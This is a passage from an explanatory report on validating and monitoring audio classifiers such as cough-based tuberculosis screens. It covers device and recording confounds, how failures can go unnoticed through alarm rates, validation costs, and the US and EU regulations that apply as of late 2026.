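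| New room or microphone position | Different noise and echo | Compare alarm rates by site |

Replaying recordings through a loudspeaker tests the phone and its software, but it doesn't show whether the patients have changed. The loudspeaker also alters the sound, so the developer should compare each phone's result with an earlier one obtained using the same loudspeaker.

### Why a failure can stay silent

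During use, the correct label for a recording often becomes available late or not at all. A clinic that orders laboratory tests only for people the classifier flags does not learn whom the classifier missed. A positive depression screen may never lead to a diagnostic interview, and a mechanic may replace a noisy bearing without checking whether it was damaged.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, 20 of whom have the disease. The next table compares the classifier at release with two ways it could fail.

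| Classifier | Alarms | True alarms | Share true | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release (80% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 212 | 16 | 7.5% | 4 |
| After noise suppression lowers the scores (40%, 90%) | 106 | 8 | 7.5% | 12 |
| After it becomes useless but flags as many people | 212 | about 4 | about 2% | about 16 |

In the second row, the classifier misses three times as many cases and raises half as many alarms, but the share of alarms that prove true is unchanged. A clinic that tracked only that share would not notice the problem. In the third row, the number of alarms stays the same but the share that prove true falls, which the clinic would learn from laboratory results, perhaps weeks later. The clinic therefore needs to track both the number of alarms and the share that prove true.

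A change in prevalence could not explain why the number of alarms halved. If prevalence doubled to 4%, the original classifier would raise 224 alarms instead of 212, and if the disease vanished, it would still raise 200. A large change in the alarm rate therefore suggests a change in the recordings or in the kind of people tested.

This is harder at small clinics. A clinic that screens 100 people a month would expect about 21 alarms, but would get 11 or fewer by chance in about 1% of months. A company monitoring 100 such clinics would therefore see about one false warning a month. It could wait for a second low month before investigating, but if the fault were real, more patients would go undiagnosed.

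Testing a random sample of people with negative results would directly measure how many cases the classifier misses. Among 100 such people, the clinic would find about 0.5 cases on average at release and 1.3 after the noise-suppression failure, but it would take many months to tell those rates apart. Developers should therefore decide before release what change in alarm rate will make a clinic stop relying on the classifier and return to its usual tests.

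### Which rules reach recording conditions?

Few of the rules and guidelines current in December 2026 mention microphones, but several apply to recording conditions in more general terms.

| Document | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine learning practice principles, from the US, Canadian and British regulators (2021) | Data that represent the patients, the use and the "measurement inputs" | Not binding |
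| EU Medical Devices Regulation, Annex I, section 17.3 | Mobile software that allows for the features of the device and for varying light or noise | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data suited to the setting of use, with attention to how developers collected them | Binding on high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 |
| STARD-AI (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy | A report of the devices and procedures that captured the data | Reporting guideline |
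| TRIPOD+AI (2024), for studies of prediction models | A report of how and when researchers measured the inputs, and how users should handle poor ones | Reporting guideline |
| ISO 13373-1, for vibration monitoring | Guidance on choosing, placing and attaching sensors, and on the machine's operating conditions | Voluntary standard |

The two reporting guidelines specify what researchers should disclose, but they don't set a required level of performance or forbid poor designs. Researchers could record patients in a clinic and controls at home, and still comply if they described this fully. The disclosure would at least let readers see the problem.

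**United States.** The main FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft, which the agency announced in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA made finishing it a lower priority for the 2026 fiscal year. It has since moved up to the top list for 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). *AI as health care*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the draft's main expectations, including validation across representative populations and monitoring for drift after release. A cough test validated on many kinds of patients but only one phone would satisfy a narrow reading of "representative populations", though not the earlier principle about measurement inputs.

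Guidance on planned changes is more developed. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the final guidance lets a manufacturer describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each. A plan for a cough test could name the checks that a new phone model must pass before the app supports it. The test would still need monitoring, because it may perform differently if a phone maker changes its noise suppression, even when the test's manufacturer has changed nothing.

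The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date the requirements start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need outside certification.

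The Act presumes that systems built to official European standards comply with it, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management was ready. Developers therefore have no official standard for what Article 10 requires of a dataset of cough recordings.

A separate reform could change which law applies. The European Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices in December 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, commentary has focused on looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*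 (2026).

The German inspection association TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act, and in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks. Its members sell such checks, so they have a commercial interest. Still, if devices did leave the Act, Article 10 might no longer apply to a cough classifier, and the clause on noise in the existing device law would matter more.

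Aggression detectors face different rules. Software that infers anger from a voice probably counts as emotion recognition, which the AI Act already bans in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. Where a detector is legal, it would probably be a stand-alone high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for those systems start to apply.

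The Omnibus exempts products under the EU's machinery law from direct application of the AI Act. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery law. The European Parliament describes this as a way to avoid overlapping rules in its press release *AI Act* (2026). A machine monitor that only helps plan maintenance may not count as high-risk, because the AI Act's product-based route to high-risk status covers safety components.

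The ISO standard in the table covers recording conditions for vibration, and ISO 29821 gives methods and sources of error for ultrasound. Neither covers ordinary audible sound. Both deal with measurement, not with how to split data for a trained classifier, so a detector that recognised individual bearings could still comply.

### Many varied devices or one standard device?

Zhang and colleagues recommend two collection strategies for tuberculosis. One of them, recording on many kinds of phone, suits an app that people download themselves, because its developer cannot choose the hardware. Validating this approach is expensive because testing ten phone models with 196 different patients each would require 1,960 patients. If each patient coughed into all ten phones at once, as the Zambian participants did with four devices, 196 would be enough. Either way, the results would provide little evidence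 about how the app performs on phones released after the test.

A standard device simplifies both the study and later monitoring. The developer can block software updates, keep the gain fixed and compare every unit with a reference tone. But clinics have to buy the device, and the manufacturer may stop making it. A standard device also does not remove confounders that come from the room or from recruitment.

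For clinics and factories, the standard device seems the better choice, because staff already control where and how they record. Zhang and colleagues recommend studying frequency response, automatic gain control, compression, microphone placement and noise processing to find out which devices are best suited to recording coughs. As a compromise, a consumer app could run only on phone models that have passed a test, though this would exclude some users.

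### Is strict validation too expensive for a cheap tool?

Recording a cough costs almost nothing, but a trial of 9,800 people could cost more than the software. A small developer may be unable to afford the trial, and clinics without laboratories might then lose a tool that was better than nothing.

The study costs little per use if the screening tool reaches many people. If each participant costs $50 to recruit, record and test, the study costs $490,000, or 49 cents per use over a million uses. At 2% prevalence, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity would produce 196,000 false alarms over those million uses, each of which would take up a follow-up test or a clinic visit.

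Developers can also save money by recruiting where the disease is common. In the CODA tuberculosis collection, 26% of participants had the disease. At that rate, about 750 participants would include 196 cases. The result would apply to clinic patients with a long-lasting cough and might overstate sensitivity in the wider community, but it would be enough to reject a poor classifier before a larger trial.

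The amount of evidence a classifier needs should depend on how its result will be used. A cough counter that helps researchers follow a trend needs to be checked against human listeners on the devices the researchers will use. A classifier that decides who does not get a tuberculosis test needs every step in the sequence, because the people it misses may go home untreated. A health service with few laboratory tests could reasonably accept a lower accuracy target, but it would still need to measure accuracy in its own clinics.
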